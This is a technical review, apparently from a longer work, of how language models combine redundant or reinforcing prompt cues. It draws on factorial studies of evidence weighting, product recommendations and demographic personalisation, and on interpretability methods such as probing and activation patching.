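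Two cues might work only together, as when one remark says that the longer river has a dam and the other says which river has a dam. Removing either remark then loses the full 30 points, whereas removing one redundant expert loses nothing. Someone deciding which sentence to delete from a prompt would need to know which pattern applied, and could not tell from the score of 15.

Two equally strong cues always share their joint effect equally, so their Shapley values depend only on the rates with neither cue and with both. These values therefore can't show whether the cues are additive or redundant, but reporting the interaction contrast alongside them does.

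A cue's value also depends on which other cues the analysis includes. If the geographer is the only expert in the prompt, the value is 30 points. Adding a redundant surveyor lowers it to 15, and adding a third redundant expert lowers it to 10, although the effect of the geographer's opinion alone has not changed.

### Two witnesses, or a witness and a copyist

A response that is less than additive need not be a mistake. Suppose that the geographer and the surveyor are each right 80% of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that either river was equally likely to be the longer before they spoke. If both choose the same river, the probability that they are right is

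0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94.1%.

If the surveyor only copies the geographer's answer, the agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. If the surveyor copies on a random half of the questions and judges independently on the rest, the probability rises to 85.7%.

Redundant information is therefore different from a redundant response. A model that becomes 94.1% confident after reading a witness and a copyist is counting the same evidence twice, and will be right only 80% of the time. A model that stays at 80% after reading two independent witnesses is ignoring evidence. The interaction contrast describes the response, but to judge whether that response is reasonable, we also need to know how the experts reached their opinions.

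Double counting matters most when another cue opposes the two that agree. If a third independent expert, who is right 90% of the time, chooses the other river, the odds in favour of the first two are 4 × 4 / 9, a probability of about 64%. If the surveyor was copying, the odds are 4/9, a probability of about 31%, and the third expert is more likely to be right.

The model's choices may not reveal its confidence. A model that always picks the more probable river will follow one 80% witness as consistently as two. Its rates are 50% with neither witness and 100% with one or both, which looks like redundancy even if its confidence rises from 80% with one witness to 94.1% with two. If every prompt also contains the opposing 90% expert, the same model's rates are 0% with neither witness or only one, and 100% with both, which looks like strong mutual reinforcement. The model combines the evidence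 in the same way in both experiments, so an experimenter should measure its probabilities where possible.

To test whether a model responds to the relation between the sources, one could add a sentence saying either that the surveyor worked independently or that the surveyor copied the geographer's answer. If the reported reliabilities are 80%, a model that does so should give about 94% when the surveyor worked independently and 80% when the surveyor copied. A rate of 80% in both cases would mean that the second opinion makes no difference even when it is new evidence.

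### Measuring redundancy in the information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide up the information that several sources give about something. Their method, partial information decomposition, separates the information from two sources into four parts. Some of it is redundant (R), because either source provides it, some is unique to A or to B (U_A and U_B), and some is synergistic (S), because it is available only from the two together:

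information from A = R + U_A

information from B = R + U_B

information from both = R + U_A + U_B + S.

If two sources are both copies of the truth, all their information is redundant. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the message.

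Standard information theory gives the left-hand side of each equation, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Williams and Beer therefore added a definition of redundancy. For each possible state of the target variable, they take the smaller of the two sources' information about that state, then average over the states.

The witness example shows how much the results depend on this definition. If either of two rivers is equally likely to be longer, learning which one is longer provides one bit of information. A witness who is right 80% of the time provides 0.278 bits. Two independent witnesses together provide 0.461 bits, while a witness and a copyist together provide only 0.278. The table compares Williams and Beer's measure with a stricter one, which counts information as redundant only if it comes from something both sources share.

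| Sources and measure | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness and copyist, either measure | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent witnesses, Williams and Beer | 0.278 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Independent witnesses, stricter measure | 0 | 0.278 | −0.096 |

Williams and Beer's measure assigns two independent witnesses the same redundancy as a witness and someone who copies them, and it counts the benefit of independence as synergy. The stricter measure distinguishes the two cases but gives negative synergy, which is hard to interpret.

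Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, criticised the original measure with a simpler example. The sources are two independent coin tosses, and the target is the pair of results. Each toss reveals a different half of the target, but the original measure gives one bit of redundancy because both tosses provide the same amount of information. Harder and colleagues' measure gives zero redundancy for the coins, but the same result as Williams and Beer's measure for the witnesses.

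Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives an example in which several measures find no unique information while others classify everything that each source provides as unique. With three or more sources, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure can have three properties that researchers want:

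- None of the parts is negative.
- Independent sources have no redundancy about a target that simply copies them.
- Relabelling the states of the target changes nothing.

One existing measure has all three when there are only two sources, so this particular conflict does not affect a two-cue experiment.

A more important limitation is that the decomposition describes only the data. Like cue validity, it is calculated from the cues and the correct answers, so it is the same for every model tested on that data. It can show that two cues carry the same information about the correct answer, but a model might use both, one or neither.

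A researcher could use the model's answers in place of the correct ones, but in ordinary data the result could be confounded in the same way as an accuracy gap. Liardi and colleagues also note that different mechanisms can produce identical statistics, and the decomposition cannot distinguish such mechanisms. If the experimenter sets the cues at random, the decomposition reflects their effects, but the four rates already show those effects without the need to choose among 19 definitions.

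Harder and colleagues distinguish redundancy already present in the sources from mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the rule that produces the output. Suppose that an output is 1 only if two independent inputs are both 1. A 0 on either input is enough to make the output 0, and they measure 0.311 bits of redundancy even though neither input reveals anything about the other. Two cues that an experimenter sets independently can likewise have redundant effects on a model because of how the model combines them.

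### Signals that race

Psychologists faced a related question when they asked people to press a button as soon as they saw a light or heard a tone. People respond faster on average when both signals occur than when only one does. They may be combining the signals, or two separate processes may be racing, with the faster one triggering the response. Because the time each process takes varies from trial to trial, a race would shorten the average response time even if neither process helped the other.

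In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller published a test that can rule out such a race. If the signals never combine, then for every time t,

P(response by t | both) ≤ P(response by t | light) + P(response by t | tone).

Suppose people respond within 200 milliseconds on 10% of trials with the light and 15% with the tone. In a race, where whichever signal finishes first triggers the response, the rate with both can be at most 25%, so a rate of 35% would be evidence that the signals combine somewhere before the response. The test assumes that neither signal's processing time changes when the other is present. A rate of 25% or less would not prove a race, because combined signals might produce only a modest gain.

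The limit is informative only for fast responses, because for slower ones the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Choices between rivers raise the same problem. If each expert settles the answer on 60% of questions, the limit for two experts is 120%, so even a rate of 100% could come from two separate chances. Weak cues make a better test. If each expert settles the answer on only 10% of questions and the model otherwise guesses, one expert gives a rate of 55%, and two that never combine give at most 60%. A rate of 70% would show that the model does more than give each expert a separate chance to decide.

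### The cost of more cues

Testing every combination of k cues takes 2ᵏ conditions. That is 4 conditions for two cues and 32 for five, but 1,024 for ten, or 512,000 prompts for a set of 500 questions.

A standard way to save money is to test only some combinations of cues and assume that interactions among three or more cues are negligible. Redundant cues violate this assumption. Suppose three experts are fully redundant, so the rate is 80% whether the prompt includes one, two or all three. An experimenter might test each expert alone and all three together, which is half of the eight conditions. The usual estimate of the geographer's effect is the average rate in the two conditions with the geographer minus the average in the two without. All four rates are 80%, so the estimate is zero for every expert, even though any one expert raises the rate by 30 points over an empty prompt.

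Removing cues in pairs can fail too, because taking any two of these experts out of the complete prompt leaves the third. With ten cues, a more useful first step is to test 22 conditions: the empty prompt, the complete prompt, each cue alone, and the complete prompt without each cue. A cue that has a large effect alone but almost none when removed from the complete prompt is probably redundant with something else, provided the response to the complete prompt is not near a ceiling. This step would miss two cues that work only as a pair and have a substitute elsewhere in the prompt, so it cannot show that a cue has no influence. It can, however, narrow the ten cues to three or four candidates, few enough to test in every combination.

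## What factorial experiments on language models have found

Three studies from 2026 tested language models with combinations of cues. In the first, whether two cues reinforced or replaced each other depended on the model. In the second, the effects of three sales claims were consistent with additivity. In the third, two demographic cues together changed a model's film recommendations by less than the sum of their separate effects. The results seem to conflict, but it is hard to say how much because the studies used different models, tasks and scales.

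### Knowing the better source and following it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 short fictional cases in which the evidence conflicts. For example, a trusted record might place a binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, while two later reports place it in the lower cabinet at noon. The model has to say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The main experiment combined three cues in a 2 × 2 × 2 design:

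- **History:** both observers behind the reports were right in 7 of 8 earlier cases, or both in only 4 of 8.
- **Quality:** the evidence shows the binder's complete label, or only part of it.
- **Independence:** the two reports come from separate observations, or both pass on the same one.

A separate test had two observers disagree, one with a record of 7 out of 8 and the other with 4 out of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and left the rest of the prompt alone. In another prompt, they asked the model which observer had the better record. These are the results for the 300 most closely matched cases:

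| Model | Named the better observer | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

The swap changed none of Qwen3.8-27B's 300 choices and all of GPT-6 Sol's, although both models could identify the better observer. Asking a model about a cue is therefore a poor way to learn whether it uses that cue. Ordinary accuracy would not have separated these two models either, because both were right every time when the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00.

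The 99.5% figure overstates how well Qwen3.8-27B knew the records. When the observers had equal records, it recognised the tie in at most 3% of cases, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran with their providers' own settings, so differences in the table may reflect these settings as well as the models.

The effect also depends on the prompt. Over all 500 cases, swapping the records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1.0 point. The effect rose to 25.6 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts just before the question, and to 64.4 points when they set the facts out as a ledger and added general advice on weighing evidence. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it never exceeded 0.6 points. An effect that is weak under one prompt can therefore be strong under another, though changing the prompt makes less difference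 for some models than for others.

### Separating the time of an event from its place in the text

Texts usually describe later events after earlier ones, so a model that favours the latest news may be responding to its timestamp or to its position in the text. Zhang and colleagues separated the two cues by timestamping the reports either 08:00 or 12:00, before or after the trusted 10:00 record, and placing either the record or the reports first. A model that relies on time should give more weight to the 12:00 reports wherever they appear.

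GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on time. Moving the reports from 08:00 to 12:00 raised its rate of choosing the reported value by 99.8 percentage points, while order changed the rate by 0.2 points. Qwen3.5-27B used both time and order. Time changed its rate by 52.3 points, and it chose a value 43.7 points less often when the text supporting that value came first.

For GPT-5.4, order had an effect of 26.0 points with the noon reports and only 1.7 with the 08:00 ones. A floor effect could explain this apparently strong interaction. Since time had an average effect of 68.2 points, the model chose the 08:00 reports at most 31.8% of the time. If it almost never chose them, order could have little effect on that rate.

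### Repeated reports and separate observations

Another set of prompts added support for a value in three steps. The first version contained one report. In the second, the same speaker repeated it. In the third, a second speaker passed on the same observation, and in the fourth, the second speaker passed on a separate one. The table gives the change at each step in percentage points:

| Model | Same speaker repeats | Second speaker, same observation | Separate observation | Sum |
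|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 18.0 |

The last step is the cleanest test of independence because both versions have two speakers and two messages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 responded strongly to a separate observation and hardly at all to copies, but half of Claude's total increase came from copies.

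GPT-6 Sol became less likely to choose a value when the speaker repeated it. Its rate of choosing the value was 42.3 points higher with independent reports than with repeated ones, but most of that difference came from the drop caused by repetition. Two independent reports raised the rate by only 18 points over a single report.

In the 2 × 2 × 2 experiment, independence had an average effect of only 0.7 points on GPT-6 Sol, probably mainly because history almost entirely determined the model's answer. Good histories raised its rate of choosing the reported value by 94.3 points on average, which left at most 5.7 points for the average effect of independence. The three-step series evidently allowed a larger effect. This explanation does not work for Qwen3.5-27B, whose response to independence also fell, from 58.7 points in the three-step series to 8.7, although history had almost no effect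 on its answers. The two arrangements must differ in some other way that affects that model.

### Cues that replace or reinforce each other

Zhang and colleagues report average effects and interactions, from which one can work out what each cue does alone. The baseline in this table is two observers with poor histories passing on the same observation, and the figures are averages over the two levels of evidence quality:

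| Model | Independence alone | Good histories alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +73.9 | +42.6 | +78.7 | −37.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +66.6 | +7.3 | +81.1 | +7.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | +5.0 | +35.4 | +67.0 | +26.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −4.2 | +89.5 | +95.0 | +9.7 |

For Claude, the two cues partly replace each other. Once the observations are independent, good histories add only about 5 points. Some shortfall is unavoidable on this scale, because the separate effects add up to more than 100 points. But the scale doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because the effects also fall short of additivity in log-odds for any baseline rate up to about 20%, and the baseline cannot have been above 21.3%. With a baseline of 10%, for example, effects that were additive in log-odds would have given a rate of about 98% with both cues, but the actual rate was about 89%.

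Grok shows the opposite pattern. Independence has little effect on Grok when the observers have poor histories and a much larger effect when they have good ones. The two cues also reinforce each other on the log-odds scale, unless Grok's baseline was below about 2%.

GPT-6 Sol's interaction is smaller, but no change of scale can remove it because the effect reverses direction. Independence raised the model's rate by about 5.5 points when the observers had good histories and lowered it by about 4 when they had poor ones. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) treats this reversal as a separate test of whether cues have fixed weights, since a cue with a fixed weight should always push the judgement in the same direction.

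The Qwen models had almost no interactions between cues, but this is weak evidence that the cues' effects are additive, since most of their separate effects were small too. In Qwen3.8-27B, the average effect of each of the three cues was smaller than 1 point. A pilot study suggested a large interaction between quality and independence, but a larger test on the Qwen models did not confirm it. Only GPT-5.4 had a three-way interaction clearly different from zero (−12.3 points).

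### Putting a price on a cue

Several of these results are hard to interpret because when a rate is already near 0% or 100%, a cue can push it only slightly further. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by using a second feature to offset the cue. They asked models to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales claim to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the cue's price-equivalent.

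These are some of the results for GPT-4o and headphones:

| Added claim | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 100% | 19.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 in 10 return it) | 72% | 22.3% |

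Six claims, including the first five, each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents range from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can also rank claims in opposite orders. The claim about buyers who keep the product won fewer choices than the claim about low stock, but GPT-4o accepted a price increase about 14 times as large for it.

A simple model shows what a price-equivalent measures. Suppose the probability of choosing the product is F(δ − λg), where δ is the pull of the cue, g is the extra price, λ is the model's sensitivity to price, and F is a rising curve with F(0) = 50%. The choice is then even when

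g = δ / λ.

A high price-equivalent can therefore mean that a cue is strong or that price has little effect on the model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing headphones with the strongest claims at more than double the price, but without any claims it also chose a product that cost 10% more than an identical one 44% of the time. So price-equivalents are safer for comparing cues within one model than for comparing models.

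Even within GPT-4o, price sensitivity varied. The choice curve was several times steeper without a cue than with a strong one. If price sensitivity (λ) depends on the cue, the price-equivalents of two cues may not add up even when their pulls do. The low-stock claim had a price-equivalent of 6.1% when its product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The researchers used both orders equally often, so the 1.6% figure is for an even mix of the two.

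### Three sales claims together

Buecheler and colleagues tested whether cues add up by giving GPT-4o product descriptions with every combination of three claims: that over 1,000 customers had chosen the product, that a store associate recommended it, and that only five were left. A neutral sentence replaced each missing claim, so every description had three added sentences.

They measured the price-equivalent of each combination for six pairs of products and found no clear interaction:

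| Claims | Interaction, in points of price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and recommendation | +2.7 | −2.6 to 7.9 |
| Popularity and low stock | −0.6 | −4.1 to 2.8 |
| Recommendation and low stock | +4.4 | −5.9 to 14.6 |
| All three | −5.7 | −12.7 to 1.3 |

The researchers also found no interaction when they analyzed the results in log-odds. They describe the results as consistent with additivity and suggest that an auditor could estimate the combined effect of several claims from their separate effects.

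That suggestion is stronger than the data support. When two cues are fully redundant, the interaction equals the negative of the weaker cue's effect. A similar claim about low stock had an effect of only 1.6%, so complete redundancy between low stock and popularity would give an interaction of about −1.6 points, which is well inside the interval. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish additive from redundant effects for that pair. For popularity and recommendation, it does rule out complete redundancy if each claim alone had an effect of more than 2.6%.

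Having only six product pairs limits the precision far more than the number of trials, which was 113,472 in the full audit. Repeating a question about the same headphones reveals little about how a model would treat other products. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim varied from 10% for one pair to more than 26% for another. GPT-4o is also old by late 2026, and the experiment tested only one claim of each kind.

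### Two demographic cues in one conversation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Each mixed conversation, which combined two kinds of hint, had four user turns, for example two hinting at race and two hinting at gender. The researchers made two controls for each mixed conversation by replacing either the race hints or the gender hints with neutral remarks. These controls are dose-matched, meaning that each has as many hints of its kind as the mixed conversation. A control with four race hints would have been misleading, because the mixed conversation could have had a smaller effect just from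 having fewer race hints.

The researchers measured how far the recommendations moved by turning the plot summaries of the five films into an embedding and calculating its distance from the embedding for a neutral conversation. In the three models for which they report this test, the distance for the mixed conversation was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the distances for its two controls.

The distance measure could produce this shortfall even if the cues were additive, because any rewording of a conversation may change which films a model recommends, whether or not the new words hint at anything. Suppose rewording alone creates a distance of 0.2 and each kind of hint adds 0.1. Each control is then 0.3 from the neutral conversation, so the predicted distance for the mixed conversation is 0.6. Its actual distance is 0.4, which is 33% less, because the sum counts the effect of rewording twice.

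Comparing two neutral conversations would show how much effect rewording has. Yan and colleagues used such a baseline to test whether single cues had any effect, but their additivity test adds the raw distances. The length of the list also limits the combined effect. If the race hints alone would replace three of the five films and the age hints alone would also replace three, the two together cannot replace six.

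A second measure avoids counting the rewording twice. The researchers had GPT-4o label films associated with particular groups and calculated the usual interaction contrast on the share of such films, with neutral conversations as the baseline. For the first kind of cue in each pair, none of the 90 contrasts was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the average was −0.07 percentage points. For the second kind, 3 of 90 were significant, all in Mistral-7B. The labels therefore give little evidence of a general shortfall, but they are a rough measure because a human annotator agreed with only 80% of them overall and 63% of those for age.

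These counts also provide a narrower test. There is little reason to expect a gender hint to change the number of films associated with race, so the contrast mainly tests whether the gender hint interferes with the race hint. In Llama-3-8B it sometimes did. Hints that the user was Black and female raised the share of race-associated films by 21.6 points over neutral, while hints that the user was Black and male raised it by only 0.4. The share of gender-associated films rose by 2.8 points with the Black and female hints and by 14.0 with the Black and male hints. But only 12 of 405 comparisons of this kind were significant, and none of those were in Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B.

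### The same cues inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations for a neutral conversation from those for one with hints, and treated the difference as the internal signal of the hints. If the signals v of two kinds of hint combine additively, then

v(mixed) = v(race) + v(gender).

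Researchers approximated the mixed signal with a weighted sum of the two single signals, choosing the weights that gave the closest match. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 for both. The fit ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across models and pairs of cues, with 1 being a perfect match. The fit averaged 0.44 when only one of the two signals was used.

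All three signals use the same neutral conversation, so they are somewhat alike regardless of the hints' effects. If the four sets of activations were otherwise unrelated and equally large, this similarity would give weights of one third and a fit of about 0.18. The actual weights and fit are much higher, so both signals seem to be present in the mixed conversation. However, the unexplained part is 30% to 42% as long as the mixed signal, which is too much to call the combination purely additive.

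The researchers then tested whether the race signal affects the recommendations. They averaged the signal over many conversations and removed that component from the activations while the model was choosing films. In conversations that hinted at race and age, this lowered Qwen3-8B's share of race-associated films by 6.0 points. An equally large change in a random direction did not lower it (+0.9 points). This is good evidence that the race signal influences the recommendations.

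Removing one signal sometimes affected the other as well. The researchers also tried subtracting up to five times the component, which removes the signal and then reverses it. In Mistral-7B, targeting gender lowered gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged (+0.4). In Qwen3-8B, targeting race lowered race-associated films by 13.0 points but also lowered age-associated films by 10.4. Of 18 such tests, seven significantly reduced the target, and only three of those left the other kind of film unchanged.

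The contrast between largely additive signals and less-than-additive recommendations is therefore tentative. The signals were measured by the fit between lists of activations and the recommendations by the distance between plot summaries, and these scales are not comparable. Yan and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the difference arises inside the model or when it turns the signals into film recommendations. The topic of a hint can also affect the recommendations directly. For example, a model may recommend a film about Black culture because the user mentioned Kwanzaa, without inferring anything about the user's race.

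### Do the studies disagree?

No model appeared in more than one of the three combination tests. The shopping test used GPT-4o, the personalisation study used five small open models, and the evidence benchmark used mostly newer models. Model, task, cue and scale all change together between the studies, so comparisons of their conclusions are confounded in the same way as cues in ordinary questions.

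The apparent conflict between the shopping and personalisation studies can be explained without assuming that the models differ. The shopping study found no interaction but could have missed a moderate one. In the personalisation study, the cues' combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, but the scale used may have created this shortfall, which almost disappeared when the study counted films. Both sets of results are compatible with cues whose effects are roughly additive on a suitable scale, with a limit on the output. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) also found that the effects of many weak, irrelevant cues were roughly additive in log-odds.

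The evidence benchmark gives much stronger evidence that models differ. On the same cases, the interaction between history and independence had opposite signs in Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Ceiling and scale effects explain only part of this difference. There is therefore unlikely to be a single answer to whether language models add cues together, especially when one cue affects how informative another is.

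Other factorial designs control for more specific confounds. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests models on questions in African languages. It names the same wrong answer in every cell of a 2 × 2 experiment, so the mention of that answer cannot explain a difference between cells. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varies how many of six simulated peers commit to an answer while the others say they are unsure, so the number of peers who agree can increase while the number who speak stays the same.

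### Which results are rational discounting?

Of the three studies, only the evidence benchmark identified the copied reports to the models, so only it can show whether they discount duplicated evidence sensibly. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 come close to the right pattern in the three-step series, because copies had little effect on them and a separate observation had a large one. Claude gave copies some of the weight that only new evidence should get. GPT-6 Sol overcorrected by treating a repeated report as weaker evidence than the same report given once, when it is no weaker.

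Besides discounting copies, a model must consider how reliable each observer is. If there are two possible values, an observer who is right in 4 of 8 cases does no better than chance, and a second such observer adds nothing. An observer who is right in 7 of 8 cases favours the reported value by 7 to 1, and two independent ones who agree favour it by 49 to 1. Independence should therefore matter only when the observers have good records. Grok comes closest to this pattern. Claude reversed it, with independence adding 74 points for observers who were right half the time and 36 for the good ones. GPT-5.4 handled copies well but still added 67 points for a second observer who was right half the time.

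A user's race and gender are separate facts, so the shortfall in the personalisation study is not discounting of this kind. The sales claims are harder to judge because low stock may be a result of popularity. If it is, a careful shopper would not count both in full, but the prompts did not include a reason for the low stock.

Outside such experiments, copies are not labelled, and similar wording is a poor test for them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that embedding models rate independent news reports of an event nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling models to consider the credibility of sources weakened their bias towards repeated information, but not enough to restore the ranking they gave the sources when nothing was repeated.

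## Evidence from inside the model and from its explanations

When a second expert's agreement makes no difference to a model's answers, experiments on prompts cannot show whether the model ignored the second opinion or merged it with the first, but the two should look different inside the model. With an open model, researchers can record every number it computes and change those numbers while it runs. Recording them, like observing a cue, gives correlational evidence, while changing them, like setting a cue, can give causal evidence.

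### Reading a cue from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a prompt from the model's activations. One could give a model many prompts in which a geographer recommends one of two rivers, record the activations, and train a probe to predict which river the geographer recommended. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information.

A probe should be able to recover the geographer's choice even from a model that always ignores geographers, because the choice is written in the prompt and the model has to process it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. A probe recovered the expert's choice about equally well in two Llama models, with an R² of 0.96 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.94 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where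 1 is perfect. But the sentence changed the larger model's answers on 64% of the questions, compared with 30% for the smaller model.

A probe can also predict the geographer's choice from activations that encode only the correct answer. If the geographer is right 90% of the time, those activations will predict the geographer's choice 90% of the time. Overlapping cues therefore make a probe's accuracy hard to interpret, just as they do a model's.

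The same difficulty arises with features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", which researchers then try to interpret. Some researchers had labelled features as reasoning features because they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated these features, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features responded. For the remaining features, a language model wrote other texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the features met the paper's definition of a reasoning feature. That definition is strict,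 since a feature that responds to "wait" could still play some part in reasoning, but greater activity on reasoning text is clearly not enough to show that a feature represents reasoning.

### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses probes to intervene on a model. They trained a linear probe for a property such as a word's part of speech, removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new linear probe did no better than chance. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. Worse predictions were evidence that the model had been using the property. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed the property.

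Deleting any part of the activations may do damage, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Eftekharizadeh found that this control can be too weak. Deleting the direction for the expert's choice from the 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly changed how it then explained its answer, and deleting a random direction with similar statistical properties had much less effect. But deleting a direction that the same procedure had fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named.

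Correlated cues also make the results of deletion hard to interpret. If one direction partly encodes both the geographer's choice and the correct answer, deleting it removes some of each, and the model may get worse for either reason. Linear deletion can also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, so a model whose performance doesn't drop may still be using the cue.

### Ablation and activation patching

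Researchers can also intervene on the parts of the network that process a cue. Many of these experiments target attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts. A drop in performance shows that the component matters, but it could matter for processing English in general rather than for using the cue.

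Activation patching is more selective because it starts from a minimal pair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
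4. Repeat for the other components.

Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is. Components that handle only those facts produce the same output for both prompts, so patching them changes nothing. Patching therefore finds components that handle the difference between the prompts. If the prompts differ in two cues, patching cannot show which cue a component handles.

Patching one component normally affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to one chosen later component, which shows whether the first component directly influences the second.

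### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, applied these methods to a cue they had planted. They put actors' names into film reviews so that a name correlated with positive or negative reviews in the training data, although it was unrelated to the film's quality. Because they controlled the names, they could measure their effect on the model's answers before looking for its source.

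Using path patching, the researchers found a few attention heads that responded to the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They could then reduce the names' influence by switching those heads off.

This is evidence that at least part of the cue's effect passed through those heads. Changing the names in the reviews could have shown that the cue had an effect, but not which heads carried it or how to repair the model without retraining it. Any effect that remains after those heads are turned off is harder to interpret, because other heads may have carried it all along or may have started to carry it only once the first ones were off.

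### Why removing and restoring give different answers

Patching can remove a component's contribution or restore it. To remove it, researchers run the original prompt and overwrite the component's activations with those from the altered prompt. To restore it, they run the altered prompt and put back the component's original activations. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests, since removal shows whether the component is necessary and restoration shows whether it is sufficient.

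Suppose that two components, A and B, produce a behaviour that scores 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one:

| How A and B combine | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring A |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, removing only A changes nothing because B still produces it. If both are needed and both have been altered, restoring only A's original activations doesn't recover the answer because B's are still altered.

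Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the gap between the two results is an interaction contrast. Let the two cues in the earlier formula be the component and the rest of the model, each in its original or its altered state. Then

removal effect − restoration effect = p(both original) − p(only component original) − p(only rest original) + p(neither original).

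In the table, this value is −1 when either component is enough, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when their contributions add. It therefore gives a simple test of whether each component's contribution adds to that of everything else combined, but it doesn't test particular pairs.

The effects of restoring and removing the same component can differ greatly in size. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference for "Mary" as the score for that name minus the score for "John". Restoring one head, which copies the right name to the output, raised this difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but removing the same head lowered it by only 0.29. For other heads, which detect that a name has occurred twice, removal had the larger effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues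 found that restoring them alone did almost nothing.

These results also depend on the choice of minimal pair. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, removal and restoration ranked the heads in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). When it used different names and repeated none of them, the correlation fell to 0.51. The swap kept a repeated name in the prompt, so the tests showed little effect from heads that detect repetition. Prompts that differ only slightly make the results easier to interpret, but they can hide components that handle what the prompts share.

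*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by whether restoration, removal or both methods find them. Those that only restoration finds belong to a group in which any one is enough, those that only removal finds belong to a group in which all are needed, and those that both find are additive. In GPT-2 small, the interchangeable connections nearly always came from components with the same function, while connections that were needed together usually came from components with different functions. The number of connections of each kind depended heavily on the search method, so these results are not a sound basis for concluding that a network is mostly additive or mostly redundant.

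### Backup heads and counterweights

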